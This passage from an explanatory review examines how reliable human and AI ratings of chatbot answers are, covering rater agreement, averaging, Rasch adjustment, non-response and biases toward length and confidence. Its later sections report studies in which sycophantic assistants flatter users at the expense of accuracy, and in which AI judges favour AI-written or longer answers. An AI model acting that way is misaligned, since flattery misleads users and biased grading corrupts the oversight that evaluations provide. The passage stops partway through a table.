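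The researchers then gave each group's written guidelines to paid online workers, who had first passed a test of agreement with the researchers. Even workers who used the same guidelines often disagreed. Kappa for information content was 0.09 with Group 1's guidelines and 0.20 with Group 2's. It was highest with Group 4's, at 0.54, although Group 4's own members had never reached the 0.7 threshold. Groups 1 and 2 had probably learned much in their meetings that they didn't write down.

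The study was small, and its own authors wrote all the guidelines. But its lesson matters for helpfulness, which people can interpret in at least as many ways as information content. For the student who wrote 3(x − 2) = 12 and got the wrong answer, one school might tell its raters that a chatbot's answer is helpful if the student can now finish the homework, and another that it is helpful if the student has to work out the next step. Raters within each school could reach a kappa of 0.9, with one school giving the worked solution a 5 and the other giving it a 2. Both sets of scores would be reliable, but people would still have to argue about which definition is right for the student.

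### What averaging several raters does

If raters' errors are independent, they partly cancel out when researchers average the scores. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much this helps. If one rater's scores have reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

If a single rater's reliability is 0.4, the average score from three raters has a reliability of 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. With five raters it is 2.0/2.6, or 0.77, and with ten it is 0.87. Each extra rater raises reliability by less than the one before.

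Averaging scores from several raters improves reliability only slightly when the raters already agree closely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 AI-generated responses, and the average correlation between two of them was 0.967. The formula predicts a reliability of 0.996 for the average of all nine, and the researchers found the same value. Few studies of helpfulness have correlations between raters near 0.967.

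Averaging all the ratings is also an alternative to deleting unusual ones. If HelpSteer2's initial kappa of 0.465 is a fair estimate of one rater's reliability, the average of five unfiltered raters would have a reliability of about 0.81. This would cost more, since the project used an average of 3.41 raters per sample.

*What Users Cannot See* compared AI judges, which are language models used in place of human raters, with the average of two experts' scores. An average contains less random error than either expert's own scores, so an AI judge can agree with it more closely than the experts agree with each other. The researchers rightly warn that this wouldn't make the AI a better judge than the experts.

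Adding raters doesn't remove a bias they all share. If everyone is impressed by long answers, the average of 100 raters will consistently reward length.

### Why noisy ratings hide real relationships

Random error in ratings also makes them correlate less with other measures. The observed correlation is, on average, the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Suppose the true correlation between an answer's helpfulness and the student's later test result is 0.6. If one person rates each answer with a reliability of 0.4, and the test has a reliability of 0.9, the observed correlation will be 0.6 × √(0.4 × 0.9), or 0.36. With five raters per answer, it will be about 0.50.

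A weak correlation between helpfulness ratings and learning may therefore mean only that the ratings were noisy. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* reports a correlation of 0.42 between lay readers' helpfulness ratings and researchers' goal scores, and noise could make this lower than the real link. Researchers who know both reliabilities can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the same square root. In the example, dividing 0.36 by 0.6 gives back the true correlation of 0.6.

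Noise in ratings pulls correlations towards zero, but it doesn't turn a positive relationship into a negative one, except by chance in a small sample. So if a large study found that students learned less from the answers they rated highest, unreliable ratings would be a poor explanation.

### Adjusting for strict and lenient raters

Averaging works badly when strict raters happen to score one assistant and lenient raters another. This can easily happen in large projects, where each person scores only a small share of the answers. The many-facet Rasch model, which school examiners have used for decades, can correct for this. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to five-point ratings of summaries, using a formula of this kind:

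ln(chance of score k ÷ chance of score k − 1) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

The left side is the log-odds of the higher of two neighbouring scores. Each term on the right moves those odds up or down:

- θ is the quality of the answer. A better answer makes the higher score more likely.
- δ is the difficulty of the criterion. It may be harder for a tutor to locate a student's mistake than to avoid making one of its own.
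- ρ is the severity of the rater.
- τₖ is the threshold for score k, which shows how hard it is to get that score rather than the one below.

Suppose an answer has a quality of 1.5, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.5, and the threshold between a 3 and a 4 is 1. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are 1.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the odds are about 1.6 to 1 in favour of the 4. For a strict rater with a severity of 0.5, the log-odds are −0.5, so the odds are about 1.6 to 1 in favour of the 3. If the four thresholds on a five-point scale are −2, −1, 1 and 2, the lenient rater will give answers of this quality an average of 4.0, and the strict rater 3.3.

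Software estimates all the terms at once from the scores, but this requires raters to overlap. If a strict and a lenient rater have scored some of the same answers, the gap between their scores on those answers shows how much they differ in severity. If they have no answers in common, and no other raters link them, nobody can tell whether the rater who gave lower scores was strict or had worse answers to score. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per answer, with plenty of overlap between them.

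In their data on news summaries, the adjustment changed which system ranked first. T5 was the top AI system by raw average, but after adjustment, two systems trained with human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the summaries written by people. Strict raters, including one who mostly used the middle of the scale, had scored one of those two systems. But the researchers fitted a separate model for each system because they could not estimate a combined one from the data, so the adjusted scores may not all share the same zero point. They describe the work as a proof of concept, and the new ranking needs confirmation.

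The thresholds can reveal a problem that agreement figures miss. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models answer ten questions about each of several thousand social media comments, to measure how hateful the comments were. The models agreed well on the question about violence, scoring 0.758 on another chance-corrected measure. But the thresholds for its five options were in the wrong order, so the options didn't work as five steps. A higher option was sometimes easier to reach than a lower one, which usually means that some middle option is never the most likely choice, however mild or hateful the comment.

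### Two experts and 249 requests for programming help

Shin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, applied the many-facet Rasch model to CodeHelp, a real AI tutor designed to help students fix their programs without giving them the solution. The researchers took 249 exchanges, one from each student, from a large university course in C++. Two experts trained together on sample exchanges and then separately scored every exchange on five criteria. Four of the criteria allowed the answer "partial", which the researchers counted as a no. Every score was therefore a yes or a no, so the model has no thresholds between scores. In the model, the log-odds of a yes equal the quality of the answer minus the difficulty of the criterion and the severity of the rater, plus a term for whether the student had supplied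 enough information.

The two experts were almost equally strict, with severities of −0.036 and +0.036. If the more lenient expert had a 50% chance of saying yes, the other had a 48% chance. Adjusting for severity therefore changed very little.

Two equally severe experts can still disagree about individual answers, since each can say yes half the time but to different exchanges. Shin and colleagues report fairly high exact agreement but low to moderate kappa, which they attribute to one response being much more common than the other. This explanation makes sense for the accuracy of the tutor's guidance, where each expert said yes to nearly 90% of exchanges and chance alone would make them agree about 80% of the time. But they said yes to only about half of exchanges when rating whether the tutor had identified the student's mistake, so a low kappa there would mean that they often disagreed.

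The study's main finding concerns which criteria were hardest to meet:

| Criterion | Share of yeses (average of both experts) | Estimated difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the mistake | 52% | 1.52 |
| Locates the mistake | 51% | 1.55 |
| Gives relevant guidance | 40% | 0.00 |
| Guidance is accurate | 89% | −1.58 |
| Next steps are correct | 85% | −1.49 |

Shin and colleagues conclude that the tutor's main weakness was diagnosis, meaning finding and locating the mistake, but the two columns are inconsistent. Both experts scored every exchange on every criterion, so a model of this kind should give the highest difficulty to the criterion with the fewest yeses. Relevant guidance had the fewest, yet the model gives it a much lower difficulty than the two diagnosis criteria. The term for the student's information is too small to explain the difference. Both columns do support the more modest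 conclusion that CodeHelp's advice was usually accurate even when the tutor had not found what the student did wrong, which a single overall score would have hidden.

The Rasch model also makes strong assumptions about raters. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that even some extended versions treat all raters as equally consistent, although some people are more careful than others. The basic model gives each rater one level of severity for everything. Suppose one teacher rates guiding questions generously and worked solutions harshly, and a second teacher does the reverse. Their average scores might be identical, so the model would find no difference in severity. Their disagreement would look like random error, even though it reflects two clear views about teaching.

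### When disagreement is real

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, restored the annotations that NVIDIA had left out of HelpSteer2. They used the scores to work out which answer in each pair a rater preferred, and how strongly. Weighted kappa for the restored data was 0.389. In 24% of pairs, raters favoured different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference.

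The researchers then read a sample of these disputed pairs and listed the likely causes, often more than one per pair. In HelpSteer2, answer length played a part in 44% of them, formatting in 32%, mistakes in an answer in 24%, and an unclear request in 22%. They conclude that most disagreement comes from differences in what people want rather than from careless rating. However, the researchers inferred these causes themselves and agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.58). The share of pairs involving mistakes is also substantial, and a rater who misses a factual error isn't expressing a different need.

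The best way to handle disagreement between raters depends on its cause. If one rater misses an algebra error in an answer, the others should outvote or correct that rater. If a request has two reasonable meanings, raters need to know what the user meant. If raters want different amounts of detail, there may be no correct score, and an average can describe an opinion that nobody holds, as when five 5s and five 1s average 3.

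Asking people to rate the same answers again after a few weeks would help to separate random error from real disagreement. Raters who change their own scores are showing random error. If two teachers repeat their scores and still disagree, they probably have different standards or different students in mind. One may picture a student with homework due tonight, and the other a student with an exam in a month. The researchers could then tell both teachers which student to picture. If their scores then agree, the original instructions were incomplete. If they don't, the teachers disagree about how to teach, and the study should report both views. Comparing students with paid raters raises the same problem, because only the students know what they needed.

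Reward models usually lose this information. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models gave the two answers in a pair scores about as far apart when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even when the training data included every rater's judgement. They also built models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. On HelpSteer2, these models scored between 0.58 and 0.65 at identifying strongly disputed pairs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the ordinary models scored slightly below 0.5. A developer could use such a model to find answers that divide people and investigate why, but it would miss many of them.

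## Does it matter who gives the rating?

The student who asked about 3(x − 2) = 12, a paid annotator, a maths teacher and an AI judge could all rate the same two answers. Even if they were equally careful, their scores could differ because they would have different information.

| Rater | What they know | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| User | What they needed, and how the answer left them | The knowledge to spot errors in a subject they are still learning |
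| Paid annotator | The guidelines and the text of the conversation | The user's situation, and what happened afterwards |
| Subject expert | Whether the answer is right, and what learners often get wrong | Time, which makes them expensive, and the user's situation |
| AI judge | The text and its instructions, at very low cost | The user's situation, and a standard that stays the same between versions |

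One kind of rater may not be enough when chatbots advise people whose partners use technology to spy on them or harass them. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), experts checked 268 chatbot answers against trusted sources, about three per question, and found 86% of the answers inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe. They used a survey of users to find out whether people could act on the advice, because they thought only survivors could know that. Some answers recommended radio-frequency detectors for finding hidden devices. The experts objected that these mostly don't work, and survey participants objected that they are complicated and expensive.

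Experts and users may agree more when users can notice errors themselves. *StudentBench* (2026) compared experts' opinions of 12 AI tutors for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, with how often students disputed the tutors' material. In the quantitative section, tutors whose examples the experts considered more accurate had fewer disputes (a rank correlation of 0.90). In the verbal section, the correlation was 0.41, which could be due to chance with only 12 tutors.

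### Annotators who agreed with each other but not with users

Many studies pay annotators to estimate how satisfied a user would be. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2026) checked such estimates against ratings from real users. Their assistant, TWIZ-v2, guided people through recipes and home repairs by voice and touchscreen, and was open to every Alexa user in the United States. They analysed 30,000 conversations from 12 months. The assistant asked for a rating from 1 to 5 at the end, and users gave one in just over 5,000 conversations (16.7%).

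The ratings averaged 3.44 and clustered around 1 and 5. Users who never started a task gave an average of 3.05, those who started one gave 3.84, and those who finished gave 4.17. But none of the 39 conversation features the researchers examined predicted the rating well. The strongest predictor, how far the user got through the task, had a correlation of only 0.26 with the rating.

The researchers then took 100 rated conversations, 20 from each point on the scale, in which users had mostly spoken rather than tapped the screen. Three annotators separately read each transcript and rated it on the same scale from the user's perspective. To calculate agreement, the researchers counted ratings of 1 and 2 as negative and 3 to 5 as positive.

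| | Correlation | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with each other | 0.70 | 80% | 0.59 |
| Annotators with users | 0.24 | 61% | 0.22 |

Chance alone would make annotators and users agree about 50% of the time, so 61% is a poor result.

The annotators were only about 0.3 points stricter than the users, which is too little to explain how often they disagreed. Ferreira and colleagues think the annotators applied stricter standards because they averaged 2.7 and users averaged 3.4, but the 3.4 comes from all 5,000 rated conversations. The annotators' sample had 20 conversations at each user rating, so its user average was exactly 3.0. Even if the annotators had taken a full point off every user's rating, only the twenty 3s would have changed from positive to negative, and agreement would still have been 80%.

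Random error probably explains some but not all of the gap. Each user rated the conversation only once, so nobody knows how reliable those ratings were. Even if their reliability was as low as 0.4, correcting for random error in both the users' and the annotators' ratings would raise the correlation only to about 0.45. The annotators probably agreed with each other because they had read the same transcripts and lacked the same information. A transcript doesn't show whether the user was cooking for guests or just browsing, or how the meal turned out.

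A study that uses annotators to stand in for users therefore can't cite the annotators' agreement with each other as evidence that they judged as users would. The researchers need ratings from at least some of the users to report how well the two sets of ratings match. The match may be better for other assistants, since a transcript of a typed chat leaves out less than a transcript of someone talking in a kitchen. With only 100 conversations, the true correlation for this assistant could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.42.

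Yet outsiders also struggle to identify emotions in written text. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) asked people and language models to identify the emotions in written posts, and compared their answers with the writers' own reports. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0 to 0.45. The language models did better than people on most emotions, but still often missed what the writer meant.

Users may be more generous when they give a rating than when they describe what happened. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) had an AI interviewer question people about a chat they had just finished. When it asked for a rating, many gave a perfect 5, but a program that scored their interview answers gave a substantial share of them a 1 or a 2. The program may also have been too harsh.

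### Students and teachers judging the same feedback

*How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, 2026) compared students' ratings with teachers' ratings. Three computer systems generated comments on language errors in more than 20,000 essay drafts by 1,899 university students learning English. Students could like or dislike each comment, and four experienced teachers scored a sample of 581 comments. The teachers gave an average of 4.12 out of 5 to comments that students liked and 3.83 to those that students disliked. The difference was not statistically significant.

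There is too little evidence to support the researchers' conclusion that teachers and students were judging fundamentally different things. Students gave only 45 dislikes in the study. The teachers also disagreed among themselves about overall quality, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.45.

One of the three systems filled in ready-made templates, and only 28% of its comments explained what was wrong and why, compared with 99% and 98% for the two systems that wrote comments with a language model. Teachers gave the template comments an average rating of 3.14, compared with 4.51 and 4.36 for the others. But students liked 90% of the template comments they rated, compared with 95% and 93%. Either the missing explanations mattered much less to students than to teachers, or a like button is too crude to show how much they mattered.

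### The people who leave no rating

Most users don't rate anything. Users of a chat assistant for software developers pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of answers, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025). In the study by Coyne and colleagues, students rated about 3% of the comments they opened, and half of the students never opened the feedback. Only 259 students left any rating, and 92% of the ratings were likes.

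Non-response, where some users leave no rating, distorts results when people's willingness to rate depends on their opinion. Suppose 500 students at a school find a chatbot helpful and 500 don't. If 10% of the first group and 2% of the second leave a rating, the school gets 50 positive ratings and 10 negative ones, or 83% approval, when the true figure is 50%. With ten times as many students and the same response rates, the result would still be 83%, but the smaller margin of error would make it look more trustworthy.

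The distortion can also go in other directions. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) warns that satisfied and dissatisfied users are both more likely to press a feedback button than people with no strong opinion. The cluster of 1s and 5s for the cooking assistant fits this pattern, although users who left no rating may have had equally strong views.

Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, tried to estimate how satisfied customers were when they left no rating. Customers of a consumer-goods company had rated only 537 of 8,880 support conversations (6%). The researchers used a language model, GPT-4.1, to estimate the customer's satisfaction in every conversation on a scale from 1 to 5. The estimates averaged 3.62 for rated conversations and 2.91 for unrated ones. If these estimates are right, the average for all customers was about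 2.95, and the company would overestimate satisfaction by two-thirds of a point if it counted only those who left ratings.

The estimates correlated at 0.65 with the ratings customers had left in the chat, so they are informative. But as the researchers acknowledge, nobody can check the estimates for customers who left no rating, and the model may make different mistakes in those conversations. Hong and Potteiger work for Dimension Labs, whose software produced the estimates.

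People who respond to a survey can differ from those who don't without changing the average rating much. In a survey of chatbot users reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 81% of the people who finished the questionnaire used chatbots every day, compared with 29% of those who stopped partway. Average satisfaction with ChatGPT was 3.83 among those who finished and 3.50 among those who stopped, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, only 20 of the people who stopped had rated ChatGPT, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

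Researchers can recruit raters to represent a population instead of relying on volunteers. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to chat with two unnamed models at once and choose between them. They recruited by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and weighted the results to match census data. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. A model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. It came second and tenth among the same age groups in Britain.

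Some of these shifts may be noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. The researchers have an interest in the result, since they work for Prolific, which supplied the participants. But the study included no one under 18, and the differences it found by age are a good reason for a school not to choose a tutor based only on adults' votes.

### AI judges of tutoring

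AI judges can score every conversation, which avoids non-response, but their ratings of teaching can differ from those of educators. For *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 210 pairs of conversations about school maths problems. A human tutor led one conversation in each pair and an AI tutor called MWPTutor led the other. A language model played the student in both. Five annotators with teaching experience compared the first five turns of each pair, without being told that any of the tutors was an AI. Three AI judges made the same comparisons twice, with the order of the two conversations reversed the second time. If reversing the order changed a judge's choice, the researchers counted a tie.

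The table shows the AI tutor's lead, which is the percentage of judgements in its favour minus the percentage in favour of the human tutor:

| Quality | Educators | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 11 points | 38 points |
| Engagement | 5 points | 49 points |
| Empathy | 13 points | 64 points |
| Scaffolding (helping the student do the work) | 11 points | 67 points |

The researchers suspect that the AI judges were biased towards text written by AI. This is plausible but may not explain the whole difference. The educators often disagreed, with kappas between 0.11 and 0.25, and random votes shrink any lead. Prolific also doesn't verify teaching experience, so some annotators may not have been educators.

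The educators also couldn't see the student's original wrong solution. When part of it matched a stored solution, MWPTutor continued from there, and the educators preferred it for engagement by 28 points. When nothing matched, MWPTutor started the problem again, and they preferred the human tutor by 17 points. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues think that starting again looked to the educators like ignoring the student, because they hadn't seen the solution.

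Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested GPT-4o as a judge against eight experienced maths tutors. The model and the tutors scored 40 replies to students' mistakes on a scale from 0 to 10. Six tutors scored each reply, and the researchers averaged their scores. The researchers defined a useful reply as one that helps students recognise and correct the mistake themselves instead of giving them the answer. By that standard, the guiding question about 3(x − 2) = 12 should score higher than the worked solution.

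The AI's scores correlated with the tutors' at 0.79 for how caring the replies were, 0.53 for how human they sounded, 0.54 for how useful they were and 0.71 for the overall score. Disagreement among the tutors doesn't explain the modest figure for usefulness. Their average usefulness scores had a reliability of 0.82, and correcting for that would raise the correlation only to about 0.60. The AI judge was therefore better at recognising a kind tone than good teaching, although with 40 replies the true correlation for usefulness could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.7.

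Cho and colleagues then used the AI's scores to compare replies written by AI with those written by expert teachers. The AI's replies scored higher if the AI had first studied examples of expert tutoring. A second AI judge, from a different company, generally supported this result. But the correlation of 0.71 doesn't show that the comparison was fair. A judge could add half a point to everything written by AI and still rank a mixed set of replies much as the tutors did. To rule this out, the researchers would need the tutors to compare the AI's replies with the experts' directly, without knowing who wrote them.

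### Severity, halo and changes between versions

Two AI judges can correlate equally well with human markers and still give very different scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models score 2,377 student essays and used the many-facet Rasch model to measure how severely each one marked. On 977 Brazilian practice essays marked out of 1,000, Llama 3.3's marks averaged 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 189 points below them, but their correlations with the human marks were almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.53. On four sets of English essays, the most and least severe AI judges differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human markers differed by about 1%.

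A new version of a model can also change the scores. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, the average for the same essays fell by 133 points. A school that made this change between two terms might conclude that its students' writing had got much worse. Scoring the same 20 essays with both the old and new versions would usually detect four of the five version changes in the study. Detecting the smallest change, of 19 points, would require about 100 essays.

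Asking the same AI judge again doesn't solve the problem. Most of the judges gave very consistent scores, but on three of the four English sets even the best judge agreed less closely with a trained marker than a second trained marker did. Comparing a judge's scores with human marks and correcting for its average severity works better, but errors remain. With a pass mark of 600, one severe judge wrongly failed 56% of the Brazilian essays. After a correction based on 100 human-marked essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. These percentages are approximate because the human marks came from online practice platforms and contain errors.

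Sunkavalli also looked for a halo effect, in which a general impression of an essay influences the scores for its separate qualities. AI judges and human markers showed no difference in this effect when they scored the same qualities of the same essays, although a first comparison had suggested that AI judges might be more prone to it. Asking the AI judge about each quality in a separate request roughly halved the effect, which makes this a simple precaution for anyone scoring a tutor on several criteria.

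AI judges and people can also find different things hard to judge. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, a panel of the larger AI judges ranked news summaries much as human experts did, with a correlation of 0.69. But how erratically the AI judges scored a summary was almost unrelated to how erratically the experts scored it (0.09). The AI judges had most trouble judging whether a summary was faithful to the facts in the article. The largest had only 14 billion parameters, so leading models may do better. Still, students also struggle to spot factual errors, and a small AI judge would be a poor choice for catching the ones they miss.

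### When an AI judge copies human faults

Developers usually test an AI judge by how well it matches human ratings. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, two AI judges agreed with human annotators on user satisfaction 59% of the time on average, while the annotators agreed with each other 47% of the time. However, the annotators were outsiders guessing what a user would prefer. An AI judge that perfectly reproduced their ratings of the cooking assistant would have had the same 0.24 correlation with the real users' ratings as the annotators did.

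An AI judge fitted to many people's ratings will learn the faults that most of them share, such as being impressed by confident writing or not knowing what the user needed. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), an AI judge's agreement with the most common human rating rose from 0.34 when only two of five annotators chose that rating to 0.63 when all five did. This is reassuring if the five were right, but the judge would probably repeat any mistake they shared.

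An AI judge can be more accurate than human raters when there is a correct answer to test it against. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a language model judged whether tutors' praise was appropriate with up to 88% accuracy, better than people working alone or with AI help. The researchers could show this only because they scored the model and the people against the same correct answers. If they had measured how closely the model matched the people, its score would have dropped whenever it was right and the people were wrong.

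Without a correct answer to compare ratings against, it can be hard to say whose judgement is wrong. Hong and Potteiger read the 83 conversations in which GPT-4.1's estimate was at least two points away from the customer's rating. In 23 of them, the model clearly made a mistake by estimating high satisfaction because the support assistant was fluent and polite, although it hadn't finished what the customer asked for. In another 29, the model gave a low estimate because the problem was still unsolved, but the customer gave a high rating, often because the assistant had passed the problem on to someone who could help. The model was wrong about how satisfied those customers were, but its low score fairly reflected what the conversation had achieved.

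## What raises a rating besides the quality of the answer?

Raters respond to an answer's tone and appearance as well as its content, and they like to hear that they are right. If the chatbot had told the student who got x = 14/3 that the working was nearly right before asking the guiding question, the student might have given the same hint a 4 instead of a 3. Some of this influence is reasonable, since a clear layout helps a reader. It becomes a problem when the same features raise the score of a wrong answer, or when a developer trains a chatbot to produce more of them.

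### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo ran an early experiment on confident wording in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023). They collected 900 answers to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of paid online workers scored each answer from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked whether each answer contained any of ten kinds of error, such as a false statement, irrelevant material or a refusal to answer a reasonable request.

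The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. False statements and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less, so an answer could get its facts wrong and keep most of its score. The estimate may be too low because it relied on the workers' own error marks. A later part of the study showed that workers missed most false statements, although errors that readers miss can't lower their ratings either.

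Workers also found it hard to judge one fault separately from another, an example of the halo effect. To check that workers were paying attention, the researchers sometimes swapped in an answer to a different request. Such an answer is useless to the reader, but it is no more likely than any other to state something false or contradict itself. Workers still marked it for each of these faults more often.

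For the second part of the study, the researchers varied the tone of the answers with instructions that the workers couldn't see. One instruction asked the model to write authoritatively and persuasively, and another asked it to sound cautious and uncertain. Separate groups again scored quality and marked errors, and a third group scored how assertive each answer was. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers for factual errors themselves. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of answers in which each side found one:

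| Tone | Workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Workers reported errors in only about one-eleventh as many assertive answers as the researchers did, but in more than half as many cautious ones. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each tone, too few to establish that assertive answers contained more errors. They were also testing their own hypothesis, which may have influenced their judgments. Still, they reported an error rate 22 percentage points higher than the workers did for assertive answers and only 5 points higher for cautious ones, a difference that is hard to explain by chance alone.

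The workers were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so at least half of them spent less than three minutes on each pair. That is enough time to notice a refusal but not to check every claim in a how-to guide. Someone in a hurry has to choose which claims to check, and confident wording makes fewer of them look doubtful.

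Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the quality score, but this probably exaggerates how much a confident tone alone raises a rating. Workers rated how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and a good answer is often persuasive because it is good. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and people dislike refusals for reasons other than their tone. The assertive instruction raised quality scores only slightly compared with no instruction. There is stronger evidence that confidence stopped workers from noticing errors.

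The models in this experiment are obsolete, so its error rates don't apply to current assistants. But the weakness it exposed was in the raters, and better models may not fix that. If an assistant is always fluent and nearly always right, readers have even less reason to check its answers, including the wrong ones.

Asking raters to look for errors before they give an overall score may help. The workers who did this gave scores that followed the errors more closely than scores from people who had never seen the list of errors. A school that wants teachers to rate a tutor's answers could therefore ask them to mark any mistakes first. However, the list then influences what the rating measures, so a fault missing from it may get less attention.

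### Length, formatting and order

Longer answers often get better ratings, but the effect varies a lot with the raters' instructions. Length had almost no effect on the HelpSteer2 scores, and the guidelines for comparing the same answers told raters to penalise irrelevant detail. Hosking and colleagues gave no such rule to the workers who scored quality, and those workers preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive.

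*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that, in a collection of human preferences, the chosen answers were slightly longer and slightly more positive in tone than the rejected ones. But length, sentiment and politeness each had only a limited influence, and none could reliably separate the two groups.

People may be right to prefer longer answers, because a longer explanation may contain more of what the reader needs. To find out, researchers have to compare preferences with a separate measure of quality. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) does this for answers to clinical questions. The answers that won pairwise comparisons were systematically longer than the ones that lost. But answers that did well in the comparisons tended to score worse on the parts of a detailed marking scheme that matter most for safety. This was true whether the description of the patient's case was short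 or long.

AI judges also tend to reward length. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared medical answers to the same question that the same AI judge had scored, controlling for which model wrote each one. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the judge's ranking on one set of questions and three places in simulated six-turn consultations. Some of this may be fair, since a longer answer can cover more points on a marking scheme. But an AI judge comparing two tutors may prefer one simply because it writes more, so the lengths of their answers are worth checking.

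Experts may be better at judging substance, but this is hard to prove. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers assessed legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality. When the lawyers compared two documents at a time, their rankings closely matched the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. When they scored each document against a detailed list of criteria, the correlation was only 0.15. The comparisons also took less than half the time.

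This is a good result for comparisons, but it doesn't show what the lawyers were responding to. The researchers produced the three levels by giving the model different prompts. A prompt that improves a document's legal reasoning could also make it longer or more polished, and a lawyer who noticed only the polish would still put the levels in the right order. To separate the effects of reasoning and style, researchers would need well-argued documents that are short and plain, and poorly argued ones that are long and elegant.

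Formatting is harder to classify as a bias, because developers often ask raters to reward it, as the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines do. In one of their examples, two answers about photosynthesis are both correct, but the longer one, which uses lists, is rated slightly better for its style, formatting and some additional facts. Rewarding these things is sensible for a general assistant, but a biology teacher with a class of 12-year-olds might choose the shorter answer.

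The order in which raters see two answers may also affect which one they prefer. In the same dataset, raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the second answer may have made a stronger impression because it was more recent, or that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Researchers can keep order from favoring one assistant by showing each assistant's answers first in half of the comparisons.

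### Taking the user's side

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured its effects in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as a person whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They read a reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the forum, and rated its quality from 1 to 7. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

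Replies that took the user's side got higher quality ratings in all three experiments. The differences were 0.64 and 0.90 points in the two experiments with imagined disputes and 0.46 points in the one with live chats, or roughly 9% to 15%. After the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic version also considered themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship.

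Participants didn't seem to recognise the sycophancy. According to a preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), they described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. If users can't tell that a chatbot is simply agreeing with them, they can't correct for it in their ratings.

The preprint's instructions for the live chatbot make the 0.46 points harder to interpret. One version had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Nobody had judged the real conflicts beforehand, so some participants may have rated the critical version low because it condemned them unfairly. The imagined disputes provide better evidence, because the critical reply matched other people's verdict. But none of the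 experiments included a neutral reply, so we can't tell how much people were rewarding agreement and how much they were punishing criticism.

Cheng and colleagues found that telling participants a person had written a reply raised its quality rating by 0.64 points, compared with identical text that other participants believed an AI had written. Rewriting some replies in a warmer, more personal voice made no significant difference to the rating.

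### An accurate assistant that people liked less

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They left one with its default behaviour, told another to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, and told the other two to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. They tested all four on general knowledge, then on questions that invite common misconceptions, and had a simulated user repeatedly argue for a wrong answer. In a separate study, people wrote two everyday emails, received feedback from one of the versions and revised their drafts.

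| Version | General knowledge | Correct after pressure | Average gain in email score (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
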